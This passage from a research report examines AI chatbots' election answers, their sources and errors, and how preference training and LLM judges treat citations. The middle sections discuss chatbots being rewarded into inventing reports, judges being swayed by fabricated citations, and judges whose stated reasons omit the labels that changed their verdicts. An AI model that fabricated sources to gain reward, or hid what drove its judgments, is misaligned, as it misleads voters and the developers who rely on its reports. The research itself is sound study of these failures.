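Chatbots also differ greatly in the sources they cite. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) collected 15,750 answers by asking five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races during the 18 days before the election. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites. Claude almost never cited either, and over half of its citations were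 to news. The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited the prediction market Kalshi more often than any site that averages polls.

A candidate's own site is as partisan as the Kalamazoo Beacon, but readers can tell that it belongs to the candidate. A chatbot that often cites campaign sites may therefore mislead people less than one that cites a few disguised partisan sites.

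Questions about how to vote lead to more official sources. For *AI and Elections*, the elections nonprofit States United classified 3,481 links from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. State and local governments accounted for 41.5%, nonprofits it considered trustworthy for 23.6%, news for 15% and Wikipedia for 12.3%. The remaining 7.6% were sites known for misleading election content or platforms such as Reddit and YouTube. Both election officials and people spreading false claims post on those platforms, and a link alone doesn't show who made a video.

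### Wrong deadlines and missing candidates

NPR reported on errors in chatbots' voting information in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The report drew on a study by Innovating for the Public Good and a separate test by NPR.

In the study's October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Gardner reports that Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. Claude once gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th district that were later than the real ones. Across all types of questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. Voting questions asked in Spanish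 led to a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). The figures for Claude suggest that people rarely ask for such recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings.

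States United found much higher accuracy. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of responses from Google's AI search and 8.2% from ChatGPT contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. The two rounds aren't directly comparable because the second covered three states instead of six and asked more types of question. During the second round, Google also began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong.

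The accurate answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT omitted declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its responses.

The Washington Post asked chatbots for about 3,000 voter guides, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*. The false information in the guides usually came from AI-generated websites. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. Overall, they named the right district about 41% of the time and a wrong one about 11% of the time. The "nearly 48-percent error rate" in the article's subheading is the rate of finding no district.

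The company Forum AI found that chatbot answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, describes the tools as "wrong 90% of the time", but answers could also fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% of answers contained at least one factual error.

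| Study | What it asked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Voting rules in places with close races | 13.9% wrong or out of date |
| States United, early 2026 | How to vote, election dates, who is running | No factual errors, but many incomplete lists |
| Washington Post, October 2026 | Voter guides for particular addresses | No district found in 48% of cases |
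| Forum AI, May 2026 | Answers to election news questions | Factual error in nearly 36% |

A chatbot could do well in one of these studies and badly in another, depending on the questions asked. Hundreds of official pages repeat the single answer to "When is the general election?", while finding the district for an address requires a map. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers on an MIT project about the midterms said it was too early for firm conclusions about chatbots' overall accuracy or bias.

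### Did these answers persuade anyone?

In these audits, researchers asked the questions and graded the answers themselves. They did not record any voter's opinion before or after, so the audits did not measure whether the answers persuaded voters.

Relatively few people may have seen such answers. In a Pew survey from late October, 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information, according to Wilkins. That is still millions of people, but only some of them will have asked about a race with a disguised site, and fewer will have believed the answer and been undecided enough for it to affect their vote.

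Hiding who runs a site could make its message more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot changed people's minds less after a warning that it was biased against their party, and readers might likewise discount the Kalamazoo Beacon if they knew who runs it. Researchers could test this by showing voters the same answer with and without that information.

A wrong registration deadline can do harm without persuading anyone, because someone who trusts a date that is a week too late may be unable to vote. The audits didn't measure how often that happened either.

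## Do human ratings and training reward answers that look sourced?

Developers use people's choices between chatbot answers to train later versions. If people tend to choose answers that look sourced, training could produce more such answers, even if the sources are poor. The evidence for this preference is mixed. Visitors to a public website tended to vote for answers with more citations, while researchers who judged scientific answers tended to choose those with fewer.

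### From votes to a training signal

In the usual method, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each answer a score that predicts those picks, and train the chatbot to write answers that score higher. The formula that links scores to picks comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

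Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Only the gap between them matters, and equal scores give each answer a 50% chance.

Suppose 100 people compare two versions of the rent control answer that differ only in the phrase "a 2021 report by the Harwick Institute found", and 60 choose the version with the phrase. The score gap that fits these votes is ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns to add that much for naming a report. It does this whether or not the report exists, because the votes don't contain that information. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that preference data generally leaves out people's reasons, which the people themselves may not know.

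Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually reward high scores but penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In theory, the best the chatbot can do under that rule is to multiply its old odds of writing one version rather than the other by

e^(gap ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A chatbot that used to name a report in 20% of its answers would then do so in about 94%. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and real answers differ in many ways at once. But a 60–40 split among readers can become a much more lopsided split in what the chatbot writes.

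The same method works for other goals. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, for example, predicted changes of opinion instead of votes.

### What visitors to Search Arena chose

Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 Search Arena conversations and 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. The conversations involved 13 models and 11,650 users in 136 countries. The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning votes.

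| What an answer had more of | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that supported the claim | 0.285 |
| Citations that were irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 |
| Citations that contradicted the claim | Not significant |

The coefficients apply to normalized differences between the two answers, so 0.209 isn't the effect of one extra citation. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit advantage in normalized citations raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, and a one-unit advantage in normalized length raises it to about 58%.

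The most worrying result is that irrelevant citations counted almost as much as supporting ones. It rests on only about 800 conversations, in which a language model split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the cited page. If the model misclassified some supporting citations as irrelevant, and vice versa, the two coefficients would look more alike than they are. Many of the irrelevant citations also led to a page on a related subject or one that supported slightly less than the answer claimed, so a voter would have had to read the page closely to notice the mismatch.

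These are only correlations. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and a model that finds more pages may also write a better answer. One version of a Perplexity model took in more search results than another and won 63.9% of its contests, compared with 57.6% for the other. It also cited more sources, so we can't tell from the votes whether people liked the extra citations or the effect of the extra search results on the answers.

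In a side experiment, the researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chatbot contest, with and without web search, and hid the search version's citations so that they wouldn't sway voters. The search version won 143 times and lost 156, with 245 ties. When the version without search competed on Search Arena, where its opponents showed citations, it won 90 times and lost 126. Citations could explain some of that change, but the questions and opponents were also different. For simple factual questions, people preferred the search version even with its citations hidden, so search seems to improve the answers themselves.

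### What researchers chose

Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in SciArena, a collection of votes by 102 researchers on answers to scientific questions. They analyzed 12,249 pairs in which both answers had citations and the researchers had a clear favorite. Different models wrote the two answers in each pair, using the same retrieved papers.

The analysis separated the number of citations from their variety, which it measured with a formula called Shannon entropy:

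variety = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2, while one that cites the same paper four times has a variety of 0.

An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5) when its advantage in variety was one standard deviation larger, but 3.5 points less likely to win (interval 1.8 to 5.3) when its advantage in the number of citations was one standard deviation larger. These estimates are correlational, though they account for the length of the answers and for how much content one had that the other lacked.

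The second dataset, ResearchQA, has only 169 usable pairs, judged by 31 people with or working toward PhDs. The pattern was the same, with a gain of 11.7 points for variety and a loss of 6.5 points for number, though the second figure was only just significant. These judges also penalized mismatches between an answer's numbered citations and its reference list by 10.1 points per standard deviation, and a reader can spot these mismatches without opening a source.

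### Why the results might differ

Part of the conflict may come from what the two studies counted. Hou and colleagues' estimate for the number of citations holds variety constant, so it mostly captures the effect of citing the same papers repeatedly. An answer that cites a new paper loses points for number but gains points for variety. Search Arena's analysis has no separate measure of variety, so its coefficient combines the two effects. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflict, because if a scientific answer were one standard deviation higher on both measures, Hou and colleagues' estimates for number and variety would still add up to a loss of about 1.8 points.

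Expertise is another possible explanation. Researchers know that a string of five names in brackets may mean very little, and they may find it tiring to read. But neither study had experts and other people judge the same answers for their citations. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of their pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The disagreement could reflect different tastes in citations or in anything else.

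The judges in both scientific datasets had access to the cited sources, but access alone is a weak explanation. Most people don't open linked sources, and Hou and colleagues don't report how often the researchers did.

The type of question doesn't explain the difference well either. On Search Arena, the link between citations and votes was strongest when users asked for analysis, such as the pros and cons of nuclear energy, and wasn't significant when they asked for practical guidance. Scientific questions are closer to analysis than to guidance, so we would expect researchers to like citations more, not less.

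A simpler possibility is that people like citations up to a point. Search Arena's answers averaged about six or seven citations, while scientific answers can have several in one sentence. A reader may find an answer more reassuring with six citations than with two, but an increase from 20 to 30 may only get in the way. Hou and colleagues assumed that each extra citation has the same effect, so their analysis couldn't detect such a turning point.

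Neither study is about politics. Search Arena's largest topics were technology comparisons and market analysis. Its questions are closer to everyday political questions than SciArena's are, but someone comparing laptops has no political position to defend.

### When a language model does the judging

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers in place of a person. The judge's choices, and any preferences they reflect, can then go into training data.

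Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena pairs to four openly available models. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for each extra standard deviation. Asterisks mark significant results.

| Judge | More varied citations | More citations | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
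| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

All four models favored variety about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. In the smaller dataset, however, the human judges favored variety more strongly than any of the models did, and they also penalized mismatched reference lists, which the models did not.

The models could not open the sources, so Hou and colleagues tested which visible errors in the references affected the models' choices. They altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Wrong years and scrambled titles made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Swapping the links, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, reduced the likelihood by only 2 to 4 points. Training on these choices would discourage references that look garbled but do little to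 discourage well-formatted references with the wrong link.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added an invented citation to one of two answers and checked whether six AI judges changed their verdicts. ChatGPT changed its verdict in 34% of cases, compared with 9% when it judged the same pair again with no citation added. GPT-4 Turbo's two rates were almost equal, at 15% and 14%. Fake web addresses had less effect than fake books and quotations. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that adding real references did not raise scores from GPT-4o-mini, which often called them unnecessary and marked the answer down.

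Newer judges still react to fake citations, though not always in the same direction. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, repeated the test with six more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, adding a fabricated citation to an answer changed 29% of verdicts, and in 89% of those changes the judge moved away from that answer. By comparison, judging an unaltered pair twice changed about 9% of verdicts across all their tests, and somewhat more on open-ended questions like these.

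That 89% may overstate the judges' dislike of fake citations. A verdict can only move away from an answer that was winning, and the paper doesn't report how often the fake citation was added to the winning answer. The tasks may also have contributed, since one item in the collection asked for a positive tweet, where a book reference would look odd whether or not the book existed.

Fake citations worked better when the judge had to decide which answer was true. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about common misconceptions and added invented studies to the wrong answers. One wrong answer claimed that "Sokolov et al." had documented that phones die if charged past 100%. They also made the right answers plainer or more hesitant. In a separate test, they made the wrong answers sound certain without adding citations. The table shows how often each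 judge chose the right answer.

| Judge | Wrong answer has fake citations | Same, after a warning about citations | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Gemma did no better than chance when fake citations were used. Yin and colleagues give no results for unaltered answers, so the first column doesn't measure the effect of citations alone. But the last column uses the same bank of questions and also compares a boosted wrong answer with a weakened right one. All three judges did far better there, which suggests that they mostly knew the facts and that the citations misled them.

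Warning an AI judge beforehand corrected more mistakes than asking it to review its own verdict. Of the 106 mistakes Claude Opus 4.6 made, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In one case, the model had chosen an answer that cited Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on vaccines and autism. Its review identified the paper as fraudulent but kept the choice because that answer addressed the question more directly.

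Differences between models may explain some of the conflicting results. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims with and without citations. Adding fabricated citations to false claims made three models err less often and three err more often, with no clear effect on the seventh. The three that improved (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini) also had the largest increases in errors, 15 to 22 points, when fabricated citations were added to true claims. They seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which helps only when the claim is false.

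Developers may not detect these habits by reading a judge's written reasons. Ye and colleagues found that judges openly praised answers for having citations. But *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels crediting an answer to an expert or dating it to 2025 shifted verdicts, and the judges' explanations rarely mentioned those labels.

### Training a model where to cite

Developers can also train a model directly on citation preferences. For *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) had 402 people compare pairs of Wikipedia sentences and choose which one needed a citation more. They had 2,596 pairs after removing broken sentences.

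Given pairs of sentences, people most often wanted citations for medical statements, and they chose sentences with numbers 61.9% of the time. All 11 models tested chose sentences with numbers less often, though GPT-5 (61.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (61.0%) came very close. The models were more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had tagged "citation needed", presumably because the tag was so common in their training data. The best model agreed with people 62.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so it isn't clear how much higher a model could score.

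Ando and Harada then trained five models with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the chosen option more likely and the rejected one less likely. Agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% in relative terms, or roughly three percentage points. Three models improved by 9% to 12%, and two got slightly worse, including the largest Llama model.

This training teaches a model which sentences should have a citation, but not how many to give or whether the citations support the sentence. It could backfire in a chatbot without search. If the chatbot learns that every percentage needs a source but has none for the 12% in its rent control answer, it may invent one.

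### Rewarding citations that hold up

A reward can include a check on sources. In the rent control example, the invented report earned 0.41 points from readers' votes. If the developer's software looked up each citation and took off one point when the source didn't exist or didn't support the sentence, the chatbot would score higher by leaving the invented report out.

Researchers have built training rewards that check citations. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the reward into parts, one of which measures whether the cited passages support the answer. *SelfCite* (Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model becomes less likely to write a statement when the cited passage is removed. This comes closer to measuring what Wallat and colleagues call a faithful citation, one that influenced the statement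 it is attached to.

Such rewards depend on the checker, which is often another language model with the weaknesses of an LLM judge. They also don't ensure that a source is worth citing, since the Kalamazoo Beacon would pass a test of whether the page supports the claim.

### Has this changed the chatbots people use?

None of these studies followed a deployed chatbot through preference training, so they don't show that such training has made chatbots cite more without supporting their claims better. Showing that would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, counting its citations and checking whether they support its claims. For the most part, only companies have the models needed for this comparison.

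Search Arena's ranking suggests that voters don't always favor models that cite more sources. Models that reason at length before answering tended to cite fewer sources than similar models that don't, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages, and they generally did well with voters. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score and cited fewer sources than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranked well below it.

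## What reduces unwarranted trust in sourced-looking answers?

For now, readers mostly have to judge for themselves whether a chatbot's sources are sound. Researchers and companies have tried to help with warnings, explanations, quotations, website ratings and software that checks citations. Many of these change how much people trust a chatbot, but far fewer clearly help people tell its good answers from its bad ones.

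### A test for a remedy

A reader who trusts nothing never falls for a fabricated citation, but also gets no use out of accurate answers. A remedy for unwarranted trust therefore has to lower trust in wrong answers more than it lowers trust in right ones. The difference between the two is the gap:

gap = mean trust in correct answers − mean trust in incorrect answers

Trust here can be a rating or the share of answers that people accept. The numbers in this example are invented.

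| | Trust in correct answers | Trust in incorrect answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| General warning | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Useful remedy | 78 | 50 | 28 |

The general warning reduced trust in wrong answers by 15 points, but it reduced trust in right answers just as much, so readers were no better at telling them apart. Measuring only trust in wrong answers would make the warning seem successful.

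To reduce unwarranted trust, a remedy has to lower people's trust in wrong answers. Widening the gap between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones isn't enough, because a remedy can do that by raising trust in right answers while people go on believing the wrong ones.

### Warnings and stated doubt

A general warning can pass this test. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Some answers were accurate, and others contained a small or large invention. In one case, the small invention changed "white" to "pale violet hue" and the large one changed it to neon green. About half the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

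On a five-point scale, the notice left ratings of accurate answers almost unchanged (3.98 without it, 4.00 with it). It lowered ratings from 3.29 to 3.13 for answers with small fabrications and from 2.56 to 2.30 for answers with large ones. The gap between ratings of accurate answers and answers with small fabrications therefore grew from 0.69 to 0.87.

The notice may have worked by prompting people to use what they already knew. If so, it wouldn't help with a report on rent control from an institute they had never heard of, and the researchers had left out obscure and polarizing subjects. People recognized only 32% of the small inventions with the notice, compared with 25% without it. The notice also made little difference to how willing they were to share invented answers.

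A similar reminder had mixed results in another experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. People answered alone, then again after seeing good or bad advice from GPT-4o. Some advice ended with a reminder to verify it, some had uncertain words highlighted in red, and some left out the final answer so that people had to work it out.

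On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. The reminder didn't help with the beans. The other two remedies mostly made people follow less advice, whether good or bad, and none of the three significantly raised the share of logic questions that people got right.

Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, which makes warnings look slightly more effective than subtracting the rates would. In the invented example above, the general warning raises the ratio from 1.14 to 1.18 even though the difference stays at 10. Li and Aral found that highlighting uncertainty also lowered trust, but they didn't compare right answers with wrong ones.

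A chatbot can also state its own doubt. In a small Seoul pilot by Sohn and colleagues, people checked the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The phrase lowered acceptance from 63.3% to 56.7% when the citation matched the answer, and from 60.0% to 50.0% when the citation was unrelated. The difference between matching and unrelated citations grew from 3.3 to 6.7 points, which is a change of only two decisions out of the 60 in each group.

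This gap also differs from the one in the test, because the researchers don't report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They also added the doubt deliberately, not because the model was less sure. In a real chatbot, "I'm not sure" would be informative only if it appeared more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Learning about errors can also make people doubt every chatbot answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About half said that invented answers had not changed their trust, while 31% said they had lost a lot of it. After seeing an example in the survey, one person wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

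### Explanations, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. In their experiment with the invented chatbot Theta, Kim and colleagues tested whether those reasons make mistakes easier to spot. The table shows how often people accepted Theta's answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
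| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose hard questions on which the wrong answer tended to look more plausible. Links meet both criteria, but explanations fail because they raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones, and the increase in the gap could be due to chance.

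Real chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without links. Adding links to explanations widened the gap by 7.6 points, less than half the 16.2 points from adding them to bare answers, though this difference could be due to chance. Adding links to a bare answer also made people take about 30 seconds longer when the answer was wrong and 11 seconds longer when it was right.

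Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a good reason to doubt Theta's answer.

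Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions for readers. However, they didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier. Highlighting contradictions also wouldn't expose the Harwick Institute's report, because an invented source can be consistent with the rest of an answer.

### Arguments for and against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers that people could rarely check themselves. High school graduates judged AI answers to difficult math and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly. Some participants saw a reasoning trace, the working text that a model produces before its final answer.

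| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper's abstract says that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these numbers don't support that. The full trace produced an equally wide gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers, and every kind of explanation produced a wider gap than the bare answer did. The arguments for and against did lower acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, while the full trace hardly changed it. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so these differences could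 easily be due to chance.

People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful most often, 83% of the time, although it led them to accept more wrong answers than any other explanation did.

Hearing both sides could be especially useful on political questions, where a one-sided answer can mislead people with true facts. If an answer about rent control left out ten reports that found the opposite, the case against it might mention them. But a chatbot would also have to argue against correct answers, and it could make up objections just as it can make up reports.

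### Passages beside the claim

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found that 62% of the studies it surveyed put citations in the text, which leaves readers to find the relevant part of the source. A chatbot could show them the passage instead. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people who judged AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another could see the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third could read an explanation from an AI asked to justify the answer.

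The researchers report how often people accepted an answer and how often they judged one correctly. With 30% of answers wrong, those two figures are enough to work out how often people accepted wrong answers:

wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

A similar sum gives the figure for right answers. The results in the table are approximate.

| What people could see | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | Seconds per answer |
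|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 90.9% | 26.3% | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84.1% | 19.3% | 64.8 | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98.1% | 59.5% | 38.6 | 25.4 |

The paragraphs did as well as the full article on this test and saved people 13 seconds per answer. The AI explanation saved more time, but people who saw it accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The previous two experiments, in which explanations didn't narrow the gap, compared an explanation with no help at all, while Irons and colleagues compared it with the source. The findings could both hold if an explanation is better than nothing but much less useful than the text.

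The researchers excluded people who rarely opened the supporting material, so their results apply only to readers who look at it. A passage printed beside a claim should be harder to skip than a link, but the experiment didn't test this because participants had to click a button to see the passages.

The paragraphs also came from a keyword search of the right article, whereas chatbots that choose their own quotations often choose badly. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports that the attached quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's medical claims, although the sections the model had read supported 85.1%. A reader who rejected every claim without a fully supporting quotation would have rejected many that the sections supported. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that having models cite exact passages made them better at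 identifying evidence, but the passages matched the claims less closely.

Other tools sort the evidence automatically. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), the software correctly classified 73.5% of the excerpts that a human judge considered supporting. *eTracer* (2026) describes a tool that highlights supporting sentences in green and contradicting ones in red, which could expose selective quotation. Its test with 30 people used highlights already known to be correct, so it didn't measure how readers would handle the software's mistakes.

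### Telling people the chatbot is biased

A warning can also be about the chatbot itself. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on economic misconceptions, the milder warning said that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party the reader opposed. A stronger version added facts about OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both groups also saw a photo of him with a politician from the party they opposed.

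Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning, a 23% smaller effect, and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, a 28% smaller effect (interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% after the stronger one. A neutral notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

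The lost persuasion was a drawback in this experiment, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and argue for the view most economists hold, for example that rent control doesn't improve the supply and quality of affordable housing. No chatbot in the experiment argued for something false, so the experiment didn't test whether the warnings would protect people from false claims.

Warnings about the chatbot would probably reduce trust in its answers without helping people tell true claims from false ones, because such a warning doesn't show which claims are wrong. If true claims moved people by 10 points and false ones by 6, a warning that cut both effects by 28% would leave them at 7.2 and 4.3 points, shrinking the gap from 4 points to 2.9.

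The stronger warning also made people write more and argue more with the chatbot. They used this effort to resist accurate information, though it could also help people expose a false claim. The warning itself came close to paltering, because its facts about Altman were true but each group read only the ones that tied him to the other party.

### Ratings for websites

When ChatGPT or Gemini cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber to NewsGuard's browser extension sees a score of 15 out of 100 beside the link, along with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". NewsGuard's May announcement (2026) describes the extension but gives no evidence that it helps readers judge answers better.

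Ratings should help most when the source itself is the problem, as with the Kalamazoo Beacon, if someone has rated the site. They can't show whether a page supports the claim it is cited for, and a high score could make an unsupported citation more convincing.

Readers also have to trust whoever gives the ratings. Sibarium (2026) criticized NewsGuard for rating Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. If people discount a chatbot they see as biased against their party, they may also discount a rating company they see that way, even when its ratings are accurate.

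People may also read the label and stop examining the argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested a similar effect with labels that credited online comments to a person, an AI or both. Without labels, people felt slightly less confident about comments with faulty reasoning than about sound ones (3.79 against 3.90). With labels, that gap was no longer statistically significant. But the size of the gap didn't differ significantly between the labeled and unlabeled groups, so this is weak evidence that labels replace scrutiny.

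### Software that checks citations

Software can also look up each citation and compare the cited page with the claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes an automatic check by Wu and colleagues of answers from seven models, which found that between 50% and 90% of the answers weren't fully supported by their sources. A checker therefore has many problems to catch, but these figures don't show whether readers judge answers better when they see its results.

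False alarms are a serious problem when most citations are good. Suppose five in every 100 citations are bad, and a checker flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 bad citations and 9.5 good ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. Readers may learn to ignore the warnings, or may stop trusting sound sources. Naser's audit, which used a strict cut-off, shows how easily software can reject genuine references.

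### Asking readers to check or changing what the model says

Links, passages and ratings help only readers who notice and act on them, and most people don't open sources. Developers can help everyone by changing the model: they can tell it to use only accurate claims, reward it for accurate citations, or have it remove citations that fail a check.

The two approaches reduce different parts of the same product:

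wrong answers believed = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

If 10% of answers are wrong and people accept 70% of those, they believe seven wrong answers in every 100. A warning that cuts acceptance of wrong answers to 50% reduces this to five. Halving the number of wrong answers instead reduces it to 3.5, without making anyone doubt the right ones. But readers may then check even less, and a model limited to accurate claims can still mislead people by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

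Developers can also limit which sources a model uses. NewsGuard has launched a chatbot that draws only on sites the company rates as reliable. Such limits could help because readers have trouble noticing bad sources. According to Pew Research Center, only 24% of people who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), web-search answers that cited untrustworthy sources scored no worse for fluency, relevance or scope than other web-search answers.

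A chatbot limited to approved sites covers fewer topics. For example, it might find nothing about a House race in one Michigan district. Whoever compiles the list of sites would also have a lot of influence over political information.

More careful readers also reject some right answers, and how much this matters depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers doesn't reflect this. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers. If people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, but only 5% of answers were wrong, they would judge 84% of answers correctly with the paragraphs and 90% with the full article. With the AI explanation, they would judge 95% correctly, because it led people to accept nearly all answers, including most of the wrong ones,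 and few answers would be wrong.

But the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. Believing a wrong registration deadline can hurt a voter far more than doubting a correct one, which may take only a minute to check on the election office's website.
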